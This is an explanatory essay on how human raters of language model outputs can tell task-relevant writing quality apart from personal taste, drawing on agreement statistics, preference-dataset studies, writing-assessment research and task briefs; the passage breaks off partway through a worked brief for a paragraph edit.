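# Separating writing quality from personal taste when people rate language model outputs

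## Where quality ends and taste begins

Much of what people ask language models to write, such as a summary, a cover letter, or an explanation of a medical term, has no answer key. Developers therefore pay people, called raters, to read the outputs and judge how good they are, a practice known as human evaluation. The rater usually did not make the request and has no use for the text. The person who made the request is the requester, and the person who will have to read the result is the intended reader.

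A rater who calls one text better may mean that it does its job better, or only that it suits their personal taste for short sentences, bullet points or a warm tone. These two judgements look the same on the rating form.

### Scores, comparisons and labels

Ratings come in two main formats. With scores, the rater gives each text a number or grade, either for the whole text or for one criterion at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of each kind. Raters for HelpSteer2 scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. Raters for MultiPref compared two responses and either declared a tie or marked one as slightly or significantly better. Subtracting one score from another gives a comparison (a 4 against a 3 becomes a slight preference),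 but scores can't be recovered from a comparison, since the winner may still be poor.

A rater who must choose between two equally good texts has little except taste to go on, so it matters whether the rating format allows ties. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) allows equal scores and warns raters against forcing a winner. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) forbids individual raters to declare a tie and leaves close cases to a majority vote of three or more raters.

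The recorded result of a pairwise comparison is a preference label. Developers use these labels to compare models and to train them, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the labels. The large companies employ full-time teams to produce the labels, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025).

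RLHF usually uses a reward model, a second model trained on preference labels that gives each response to a request a single score. It learns to score preferred responses above rejected ones, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. A preference label alone doesn't show why the rater chose that response. If raters kept picking bulleted answers because they like bullets, rewarding bullets would fit the labels as well as rewarding clarity, and the language model would learn to write bullets.

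### Agreement beyond chance

An obvious check on ratings is whether raters agree with each other. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people choosing at random between two options will still match about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer.

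Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of texts, each pair with one bulleted text and one in prose. Both pick the bullets in 40 pairs and the prose in 30, so they agree on 70. Overall, the first rater picks bullets 60 times and the second 50 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both pick bullets in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of pairs and prose in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

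Now suppose both raters strongly prefer bullets. Each picks them in 90 of 100 pairs, and they agree on bullets in 82 pairs and on prose in 2. Raw agreement rises to 84%, but chance agreement rises to 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses this "kappa paradox" and the alternatives to Cohen's measure. Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing ratings and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

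*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule that agreement values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong, while James points out that no such thresholds are universally accepted. A low value may come from vague instructions, poor training or a subjective question. But two raters who both like bullet points can agree almost perfectly, and neither kappa nor alpha can distinguish their shared taste from a shared perception of quality.

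### A test for task relevance

A workable test for separating quality from taste is based on the reasons for a judgement, since agreement between raters cannot settle the question. A judgement is task-relevant if the rater can justify it from the request, the intended reader, the purpose of the text, or a convention binding on that kind of text. If not, it is personal taste. Another person must also be able to check the reason without sharing the rater's preference. Otherwise, almost anyone could pass the test by turning "I like bullets" into "readers like bullets".

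For example, a company secretary might ask for a 100-word summary of a report on moving a warehouse. The readers are directors who will vote on the move next week, and the secretary wants all costs in pounds. One model writes five bullets and another writes a single paragraph, both 100 words long. Raters leave six comments.

| Rater's comment | Possible ground | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The bullets never mention that the saving depends on the landlord's consent." | Purpose: the directors are voting on that saving | Task-relevant |
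| "The paragraph gives the cost in euros." | Request: the secretary asked for pounds | Task-relevant |
| "The paragraph says 'WMS' and never spells it out." | Reader: several directors come from outside the trade | Task-relevant |
| "Bullets are easier to scan." | Reader, if these directors do scan | Taste as it stands |
| "A paragraph looks more professional." | Convention, if the company has one for board papers | Taste unless the rule exists |
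| "Too many short sentences for me." | None | Taste |

The fourth and fifth comments could be about either quality or taste, depending on what the directors need. If the secretary mentioned that they get through thirty papers on the train, a rater has a reason to favour an answer that is easy to scan. If they need to follow why the saving depends on the landlord, a paragraph that explains the connection may serve them better. Format is therefore not always a matter of taste. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tell raters to judge the content of a response and ignore its presentation. This keeps out a good deal of taste, but it also keeps out the comment that the requester asked for a table. The instructions behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) are more selective. They have raters penalise an answer that isn't in the right language, which the request normally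 settles, and check whether code follows established coding styles, which are binding conventions.

### Whose taste

Under the test, the rater's own preferences don't count, but some of the requester's and the intended reader's do. A requester's preference counts once stated. "Use bullets, I can't stand paragraphs" may be pure whim, but it is now part of the task, so even a rater who prefers paragraphs has to mark them down. The intended reader's preference counts when there is evidence of it, such as a chair's habit of sending back anything with bullets in it.

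A request can determine part of what makes a response good and leave the rest open. One request in MultiPref was for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. A plain recipe would fail, but raters choosing between two recipes that both sound like Carroll can go only by which they like better, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably classify their disagreement as aesthetic taste. They also treat technical depth as a matter of style, where individual taste mostly drives the choice, but their example is less convincing. The requester had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and was not sure what it meant. Raters can infer from this what the reader knows, so they have a reason to prefer the simpler explanation. Someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift has given no such hint, so a rater choosing between a 356-word answer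 and a 53-word one is mostly guessing.

Sometimes the rater and the requester are the same person, as in *Users as Annotators*, where people choose between two answers to their own prompts. Their preference is then direct evidence of what they wanted, although nobody controls how carefully they read the answers before choosing.

### Ranking, evaluating, liking

Teachers of writing had this problem long before language models. Elbow (1993), in *Ranking, Evaluating and Liking*, sorted teachers' judgements of student papers into three kinds. By ranking, he means summing up a judgement in a single number or grade, not putting papers in order. Evaluating means pointing out the strengths and weaknesses of different features. Liking is separate, and he finds it sensible to say "This is terrible, but I like it."

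An overall score from 1 to 5 is a ranking, and an overall pairwise preference is close to one, since it also reduces everything the rater noticed to one verdict. Elbow's main complaint about ranking is that readers disagree on the number. One reader may forgive a confusing structure for the sake of a strong voice while another does not, and this difference isn't visible in the grade. He expects readers to agree more on separate statements about structure or sentences than on the total, but he bases this on years of running assessment sessions and gives no figures. He also distrusts the agreement that exam boards achieve, because they get it by training scorers to set aside the criteria they normally read by. He therefore thinks it shows little about how real readers value texts.

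Writing teachers replied to Elbow the following year in *Five Comments on Peter Elbow's "Ranking, Evaluating, and Liking"* (Brown, Lindblom and colleagues, 1994). Barbara Duffelmeyer's comment comes closest to the test above. She argues that a piece is better when it works better for its purpose, audience and context, whether or not the teacher likes it. Amanda Brown objects that grades may vary between contexts and still be consistent enough within one to be useful. Carol Dietrich and Rolf Norgaard make the stronger objection that feature-by-feature evaluation also rests on somebody's values, and that Elbow does not explain whose.

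Elbow did not want teachers to suppress their liking; he thought they criticised better when they liked a piece. His separation of liking from judging quality also applies to rating. A rater who can record "I enjoyed this one more, and the other one does the job" gives two pieces of information that an overall preference would blur together.

### One standard or many views

Some projects need the imposed agreement that Elbow criticized in exam boards. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels from people. In prescriptive annotation, written guidelines set one standard, and every rater applies it regardless of personal opinion. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues consider neither superior. But if a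 dataset's makers choose neither, the labels don't follow a consistent standard or show an interpretable spread of opinion.

In their experiment, 60 people, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that the post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but was given only a short definition of hate speech.

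| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the control group, who were asked about criteria that were not spelled out, agreed with each other no more than raters who were asked about their feelings. A form that asks which text is "better written" puts raters in much the same position. The finding may not fully carry over to writing quality, because it is easier to write rules for a yes-or-no question about hate speech than for the quality of a paragraph. High agreement under guidelines also does not show that the guidelines are right.

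The test for task relevance belongs to prescriptive annotation, where a disagreement between two raters indicates that a guideline was misapplied or that the guidelines have a gap, and someone should find out which. In descriptive annotation, the raters may hold different opinions or one may have misread something, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines never cover every case, so some personal judgement always remains.

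Studies of model outputs use both schemes. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had raters choose the report that better satisfied the information need in the request, and admitted only raters who had matched agreed answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had raters choose the answer they would "prefer to like or endorse". *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), on healthcare chatbots, mixed the two. Its raters had guidelines for scoring clarity and helpfulness, but none on what makes a good response when they compared answers side by side. Both questions are useful, but training a model on what people would endorse does not justify claiming that it writes better.

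### Are standards only shared taste?

A sceptic can reply that there is no real line between quality and taste, because the conventions of good prose are themselves the tastes of a group, often an educated and powerful one. On this view, a rater who appeals to convention is only appealing to a taste that has more support.

In *Do we need a single standard of value for institutional assessment?*, Elbow (2006) argues that good writing is a social construction and that several competing groups are constructing it at once. Many readers at first saw no merit in the *New Yorker* stories of the 1950s and 1960s, in which nothing happened and there was no ending, but came to value such stories because of the magazine's standing. The critic E. D. Hirsch tried to score prose by how long readers took to understand it, but this wasn't a neutral measure because the same text was quick for some readers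 and slow for others.

Most of this seems right, but it doesn't undermine the test, which requires only that a convention apply to the text being rated, even if the convention began as shared taste. A rule that board papers open with the decision sought may have begun as one chairman's preference. A summary that buries the decision still fails directors who look for it in the first line, and a rater who says so is reporting a fact about those directors. Elbow himself accepts that communities agree on conventions, though he denies that they agree on value.

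He also records an answer from Ed White, a defender of holistic scoring, who argued that something like a single standard appears once genre, purpose and context are better controlled. Elbow grants this for narrow tasks such as a memo summarising a meeting, though even there he has seen people dispute whether a summary was accurate. He finds widespread disagreement about texts that have to persuade or analyse. The warehouse summary is a similarly narrow task, which is largely why its table was easy to fill in.

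The objection is partly right, because raters can easily mistake the conventions of their own schooling for universal ones. Elbow cites the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith, who suspected that wherever readers agree widely, someone has suppressed a difference, usually at the expense of particular groups. A rater who invokes a convention should therefore be able to say whose it is and why it applies to the text. Criteria can also be wrong. In a class that Elbow discusses, the students had voted on a common set of criteria, and one of them then read a paper that she thought was great but that didn't fit them. A rater in her position should apply the criteria and record the objection, because the criteria may need to change.

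### Fiction and poetry

The test is much harder to apply to fiction and poetry. When someone asks for a story to enjoy, the purpose is to please, and "I liked it" begins to look like a justification. Part of the test still applies, since a sonnet has fourteen lines and a requester who wanted the dog in a story to live can complain if it dies. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had raters judge this checkable part, constraint following, separately from overall quality. When a poem is for a mother's seventieth birthday, her taste is part of the task, even if the rater can only guess at it.

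Quality and taste become hard to separate when a story is written for no particular reader. A rater's liking is then evidence of how one reader responded, and the value of that evidence depends on who the other readers will be. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled individual readers' preferences from measurable features of the texts and sorted the readers into two clusters. General readers fell mostly into one cluster, while a group that included literature students was spread over both. This suggests that the make-up of a panel could determine which story gets the higher rating.

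Training raters to a common standard helps less than it seems to. The dataset in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) consists of 1,800 pairs of mostly creative texts in English and Chinese, screened for errors. Eleven raters with eight hours of training scored the texts on a four-point scale with "creative" at the top. Pairs stayed in the dataset only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. Standard reward models, which return only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Among reward models that write out their reasoning before judging, the best reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the raters' choices did contain a pattern that a model could find. That pattern may not be quality, however. When three raters each choose one of two texts, at least two always agree, so the agreement rule is a weak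 filter. The top score also depends on what the eleven raters learned to call creative.

The difficulty extends beyond literature. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) defines a domain as creative when experts in the field, rather than criteria fixed beforehand, decide the value of its products, so it counts mathematics and programming as creative too. An experienced editor may be right that a paragraph is lifeless but unable to say why. The test classifies that judgement as taste, which will sometimes be a mistake.

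For texts like these, descriptive annotation is the more honest method. Researchers decide whose tastes count, ask those people, and report the answers as what they liked. This is expensive because, by Röttger and colleagues' estimate, a representative range of views requires dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements for each pair of responses to open-ended requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asked for three to five and dropped the samples on which raters differed widely.

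## How much raters disagree about writing

Even experienced readers disagree widely about the same piece of writing. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen, giving each paper one of nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers deliberately left the grading uncontrolled to see how far educated people differ before anyone trains them to agree.

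Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, one unusual reader can add a grade to a paper's tally. The correlation between readers is a better measure. It is 1 when two readers' grades move in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated, and the median across pairs of readers was 0.31. Squaring that gives about 0.10, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's. The papers also varied widely in quality, which makes agreement easier, whereas two answers from good language models are often much closer in quality than two freshman essays.

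Averaging over readers helps a lot. If any two readers correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average grades of two separate panels of $k$ readers each:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.31, the average ratings of two panels of three would correlate at 0.57, of two panels of ten at 0.82, and of two panels of 53 at 0.96. A large panel can therefore give very stable results even though its members disagree. But the formula assumes that both panels come from the same pool of readers, so averaging does not remove a taste that most of the pool shares.

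### Schools of thought

Diederich and colleagues looked for a pattern in the disagreement by correlating the readers' grades and applying factor analysis, which identifies groups of readers whose grades move together more closely than general agreement would explain. They found substantial agreement on the papers' general merit, as well as five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the corresponding factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavor. Profession was a poor guide to how someone graded, and readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with their own colleagues.

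Most of these factors are not matters of personal taste. Nearly any reader finds organisation and correct mechanics useful. The schools seem to have differed over how much each property should count, which often can be decided by looking at the task. A manager reading a cover letter may have good reason to care about spelling, while a tutor reading a first draft may care mostly about the ideas. In uncontrolled grading, each reader has to decide alone how much each property counts.

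The number of schools is uncertain. In an earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed the grades that 20 readers gave 38 essays. They too found a large general factor, but only three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance. The 1961 study's groups are more credible because it had far more data, but researchers using factor analysis always have some choice over how many factors to keep and what to call them.

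Later scholars of writing assessment, including Haswell, criticised the 1961 study for reducing the many ways people respond to writing to a handful of factors. Diederich had turned those factors into a scoring scale that totals eight weighted criteria. Haswell now thinks the criticism was partly unfair, because Diederich meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" in which teachers could resolve their differences. But others used it simply to mark papers. When it is used that way, the weights determine which school of thought prevails, even though no one has argued for it.

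The five schools explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variation in grades was either random error or individual readers' preferences, which Diederich and colleagues count together. The two can't be separated when each reader grades each paper only once. A reader who gave an essay a low grade may have a lasting dislike of its style, or may have been tired when reading it.

### Preference data for language models

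Ratings of model outputs show similar disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had released only combined labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters in total | 189, from the recruitment site Prolific | about 1,000, from the labelling company Scale AI |
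| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

A pair counts as diverging if the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, a gap of two or more points between the scores counts as more than a slight preference. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because preferences were obtained differently in each dataset and the number of raters affects the chance that one of them disagrees.

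You also can't tell from the share of diverging pairs alone whether raters have different tastes or make occasional mistakes. Suppose one response in every pair really is better, and each of four raters independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. All four then choose the same response in 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 66% of pairs, which leaves 34% with a dissenter. Mistakes alone would therefore produce a share not far below MultiPref's 39%.

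Kappa makes the innocent explanation harder to believe. In the same example, two raters agree on 82% of pairs. If each response is equally likely to be the better one, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa comes out at 0.64. The actual values are much lower. They are quadratically weighted, meaning that the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

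Here $i$ and $j$ are two raters' positions on the scale from "first response significantly better" to "second response significantly better", $O_{ij}$ is how often that combination occurred, and $E_{ij}$ is how often it would occur by chance. On a five-step scale, two significant preferences in opposite directions count as 16 times as much disagreement as a slight and a significant preference in the same direction. Slips at a rate of one in ten would not lower kappa this much, but many pairs of nearly equal responses could, because raters would then have little to agree about.

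HelpSteer2's creators removed the samples with the most disagreement before release, so the released version makes the raters look more united than they were. Zhang and colleagues put those samples back. Removing them also matters for training, because standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when raters diverge as when they agree.

### Why the raters differed

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

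| Cause | What the raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail, explanation or illustration to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | When to use lists and headings, and how to arrange them | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which creative or similar piece was more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which valid interpretation of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
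| Errors | Whether there was an error, or how much it mattered | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing was better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answer against refusal | Whether to comply at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the task can't be done | 4% | 4% |

The three authors agreed moderately well on the causes. Cohen's kappa, with only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are small. With 50 pairs, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and even with 100 pairs it would be nearly 10. Verbosity is clearly a more common cause than complexity, but the gap between 38% and 44% is too small to be meaningful, and the gap between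 20% and 32% for format may be too.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They say factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of cases. The evidence counts against treating every dissenting rater as careless, because errors appear in only 14% and 24% of diverging pairs. Even in those pairs, both raters may have seen the error and disagreed about how serious it was.

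But "predilection" is too broad a word for what the 75% contains, because some of it comes from unclear requests rather than differences in taste. One HelpSteer2 request reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it produced a command prompt and asked what to do next. Two raters with the same taste in prose could choose differently if one thought the requester wanted a character sketch and the other thought they wanted a working simulation. One more sentence in the request would have removed the ambiguity. The same is true of many disputes over complexity and some over length.

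The study coded only the pairs on which raters diverged, so there is no comparison with pairs on which they agreed. Two answers from language models nearly always differ in length, and often in layout. A coder looking for the cause of a disagreement will therefore find a difference in verbosity in most pairs, including those where one rater clicked the wrong button. If length differed just as much in the agreed pairs, the 38% and 44% would be weak evidence that length caused the disagreements. This kind of coding will also tend to undercount carelessness, which doesn't show in the two texts.

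Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters often disagree about verbosity, although earlier work had found that raters as a group lean towards longer answers. A group can favour longer answers on average even when many of its members prefer shorter ones, so correcting for the average leaves their disagreement unchanged.

Both datasets consist of general requests to a chatbot. Many of the disputes in MultiPref are about whether or how to refuse a request, which has little to do with writing. The overall rates of 39% and 24% therefore don't measure how often raters disagree about prose.

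### Agreement on content, style and usefulness

If taste is a large part of the problem, raters should agree more about what a text covers than about how it sounds. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked raters about each separately. Three raters saw a sample of an author's writing, a request to write in that author's style, and two responses from the same model, which had been given examples of the author's style for only one of them. They judged 396 items, then judged 129 of them again a month later.

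| Label in the study | What the raters had to decide | First round | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Which response better covers what the request asks for | 0.779 | 0.736 |
| Style | Which response better reflects the sample author's style | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| Copy-editing | Which response they would use to write their own answer | 0.400 | 0.385 |

The style question asks how well a response matches a given author, regardless of whether the rater likes that author's prose. Raters may disagree because the match was hard to see, so their disagreement is not direct evidence of differing taste. Despite its name, the copy-editing question asks what the rater would find useful, not how well a text was corrected. That makes it the most personal of the three questions, and it is also the one raters agree on least.

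The numbers are plain agreement ratios with no correction for chance. Jangra and colleagues point out that chance agreement would be 0.2 if the five answers were equally popular, but they were far from it. On all three questions, raters most often answered "both", meaning that the two responses were similar. The three raters made a definite choice between the responses in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 items. Two people who each answered "both" 80% of the time at random, without reading the responses, would agree on that answer in 64% of cases, which is almost exactly the figure for style.

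The drop for copy-editing may come partly from the form. Raters with no preference could say they would combine the two responses or that they would use either one, and the study counted these as different answers, so two equally indifferent raters could appear to disagree. The order of the three figures fits the idea that style is more subjective than content, and Jangra and colleagues note that earlier work points the same way, but the size of the gaps is less reliable.

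### The same rater on a second occasion

Two raters may disagree because they have different settled views or because neither has much of a view, and asking them the same question twice can help separate these explanations. Suppose one rater prefers a bulleted summary and another prefers the prose version. If both make the same choice a month later, they probably have settled views, which may come from taste or from different ideas of what the reader needs. If both switch, neither had much of a view.

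The second round in the study by Jangra and colleagues comes close to testing whether raters are consistent with themselves, but the paper describes the results ambiguously. In one place, the later figures can be read as agreement among the three raters in the second round. In another, the 0.385 for copy-editing is agreement "across the two annotation studies". If the figures measure agreement among the raters, the group was about as divided as before, and we can't tell whether any individual changed their mind. If they measure agreement between the two rounds, raters often contradicted themselves about which response they would use, which would be worrying.

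Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether a rater's answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They cite sixty years of behavioural science, which has found that people give answers without holding an opinion, form preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, and interpret identical questions differently. They place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no signal, to genuine preferences. A rater who must choose between two equally serviceable paragraphs could easily give a non-attitude, which would reveal neither the quality of the paragraphs nor the rater's taste.

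In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was systematic and pushed the results in a particular direction, whereas random empty answers would mostly cancel out in a large dataset. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would flip some verdicts, since a smaller panel has a less stable majority, and inconsistent raters may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more lenient. The ratings also concern harm, which people judge using moral views they may never have put into words. Raters could be more consistent than this about whether a paragraph is clear, or less consistent about whether its tone is pleasant, so the 18.6% figure can't be applied to writing.

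## Stating the task before anyone rates

Raters who aren't told who a text is for have to imagine a reader, and the easiest reader to imagine is themselves. An accountant will probably find an explanation of compound interest too long because they already know most of it, while a sixteen-year-old opening a first savings account might need every sentence. Both would be right about their own needs, but the accountant's rating would appear on the form only as "too long", as if that were true for every reader.

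*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested the effect of adding context to vague requests, in the form of synthetic follow-up questions and answers. Evaluators who saw this context relied on surface properties such as style 5 to 7 percentage points less often. The improvement is modest, and because the answers were synthetic, the evaluators were judging on behalf of a plausible requester rather than the real one.

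A project can supply the missing information in a task brief, a short statement of what the text is for and what it has to do. Someone writes the brief before rating begins, and every rater of that task works from it.

### Writing the brief

A brief for a writing task has eight entries:

- the intended reader
- what that reader already knows
- the purpose of the text
- the required length
- the required format
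- the tone the requester asked for
- what the model may change in any text the requester supplied
- what counts as failure, however good the rest is

Whoever writes the brief should see the request and anything that came with it, but not the outputs. Someone who has already read two summaries and liked the bulleted one can easily persuade themselves that the reader is in a hurry.

Most requests include only one or two of the following: reader, purpose, format and length. Whoever states the task has to infer the rest from evidence such as the wording of the request, the supplied text, earlier messages or conventions for that kind of document. Take the request "Write an email to my landlord about the broken heating." The reader is the landlord, who knows the flat but may not know the heating is broken. The purpose is almost certainly to get it repaired. The format is an email, which normally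 has a greeting and a sign-off. The length is unspecified, but a landlord needs only a few facts to arrange a repair, so a three-page email would need justification.

Tone is harder to specify because this could be the tenant's first message or their fifth, and someone who has been cold for a month may want to sound angry. The brief should mark the tone as unknown, so raters can't reward or penalise an email for being firm or friendly. The failure entry follows from the purpose. An email fails if it never asks for a repair. It also fails if it invents the date when the heating stopped, because the tenant might send it without noticing.

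Whoever writes the brief should be able to point to the evidence for each inference, and a second person with the same evidence should usually reach the same conclusion. To check this, two people can separately write briefs for a sample of requests. Entries that differ are probably guesses and should be changed to "unknown".

### Requests with several readings

Sometimes the whole task is unclear, as with the HelpSteer2 request to "pretend you are a postgresql server". The brief can list the plausible readings and have raters judge each response by the reading it follows. If two responses follow different readings and both are good, neither is better, and the pair is useful only if raters can record a tie.

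The guidelines behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* are less clear about how to rate responses to ambiguous requests. Raters must not penalize a response for ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural interpretation of the request. But when they compare two responses, they should generally prefer the one that addresses the ambiguity. A rater choosing between a good guess and a good clarifying question could therefore justify either choice.

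A project should discard a request if something essential is missing, such as an essay the requester forgot to attach, or if the entries that would decide between the responses are all unknown. HelpSteer3 raters skip requests to summarise a file whose contents aren't in the conversation. They also skip requests for reasons such as private data, unsafe content and unsuitable languages, but not for having no discernible reader or purpose. A project shouldn't discard too freely, though, because people often send vague requests, and a dataset without them would show little about how well a model handles them.

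### How far an edit may go

For editing requests, the most important entry is usually what the model may change. Professional editors often agree on this with the client beforehand, so that a client who wants only the commas checked doesn't get a new opening paragraph. Editors name and divide the levels of editing differently, but four grades of permission cover most requests to a language model. The table applies them to this sentence: "The survey shows that most visitor's like the café, however it might be the case that the prices are too high." Each grade also permits everything in the rows above it.

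| Grade | What may change | Typical request | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | Errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation | "Check this for typos" | "The survey shows that most visitors like the café; however, it might be the case that the prices are too high." |
| Copyedit | Wordy or awkward phrases, inconsistent usage | "Clean this up" | "The survey shows that most visitors like the café; however, the prices might be too high." |
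| Improve | Sentence structure, order, transitions | "Make this flow better" | "Most visitors like the café, according to the survey, but the prices might be too high." |
| Rewrite | Any wording, structure or tone | "Rewrite this for our newsletter" | "Good news from our survey: most of you like the café. Our prices, though, might be too high." |

All four versions keep "most" and "might". Even when the model is allowed to rewrite the text, it can change only how the claims are expressed, so it can't turn a possible problem with prices into a definite one.

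Requesters rarely use editing terms as an editor would. "Can you fix this?" could mean proofreading or a heavier edit. A sensible default is the lightest edit that would do what the requester asked, because they can ask for more, while unwanted changes are hard to find in a long text. But this default is sometimes wrong. Someone who pastes in a cover letter written in their second language and asks for a fix may want much more than corrected punctuation. If many of the letter's sentences are grammatical but awkward, the brief can allow either proofreading or copyediting.

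### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published how they want their models to read such requests, and both favour restraint. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-access Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in their essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one in a program, but not necessarily to fix them. The equivalent for an essay would be to mention a suspicious date in a note without changing it.

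Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should change only what the requester asked it to change. In a live chat, it may add that other changes are warranted, but if another program will use the output, it should make no comment. In OpenAI's example, the model is asked only to label the types of data in a piece of code that should find the smallest number in a list but returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The model should add the labels and leave the bug in place, then mention the bug if it is in a chat. OpenAI doesn't list proofreading or tightening among its examples, but the rule suits them well.

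Only an explicit instruction can override the Spec's rule against overstepping, whereas hints in the context can override its weaker default of writing clearly and directly. Greater clarity therefore doesn't justify a rewrite the user didn't request. OpenAI has since updated the Spec, in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't concern editing.

OpenAI leaves more to judgement on length and structure. It wants detailed answers on complicated topics and short ones to simple factual questions, with lists and bold type only where they help the user scan the answer. Both companies want the model to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, although OpenAI restricts this to live chats. A brief should therefore state whether a clarifying question counts as a good answer. Otherwise, raters who find such questions annoying may mark them all down.

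These rules describe what a company wants from its model, so they aren't evidence of what a particular requester wanted. A developer rating its own model can reasonably use its rules to fill gaps in a brief, but someone comparing models from several companies can't, because this would favour the company that wrote the rules.

### A brief for "tighten this paragraph"

Suppose a requester writes only "Tighten this paragraph" and pastes in the following 67 words:

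> The boiler in the community hall has stopped working, so the Tuesday art class will most likely move to the library for about three weeks. The library has no lift, so anyone who has difficulty with stairs should contact Maureen before Friday.

The paragraph itself provides most of the brief.

| Entry | Brief | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | People who attend the Tuesday art class | The paragraph tells them where the class will be |
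| What they know | The class, the hall and Maureen, but perhaps not the library's stairs | The writer explains the lift but not who Maureen is |
| Purpose | To prepare people for the move, and to have anyone who struggles with stairs contact Maureen in time | The content of the paragraph |
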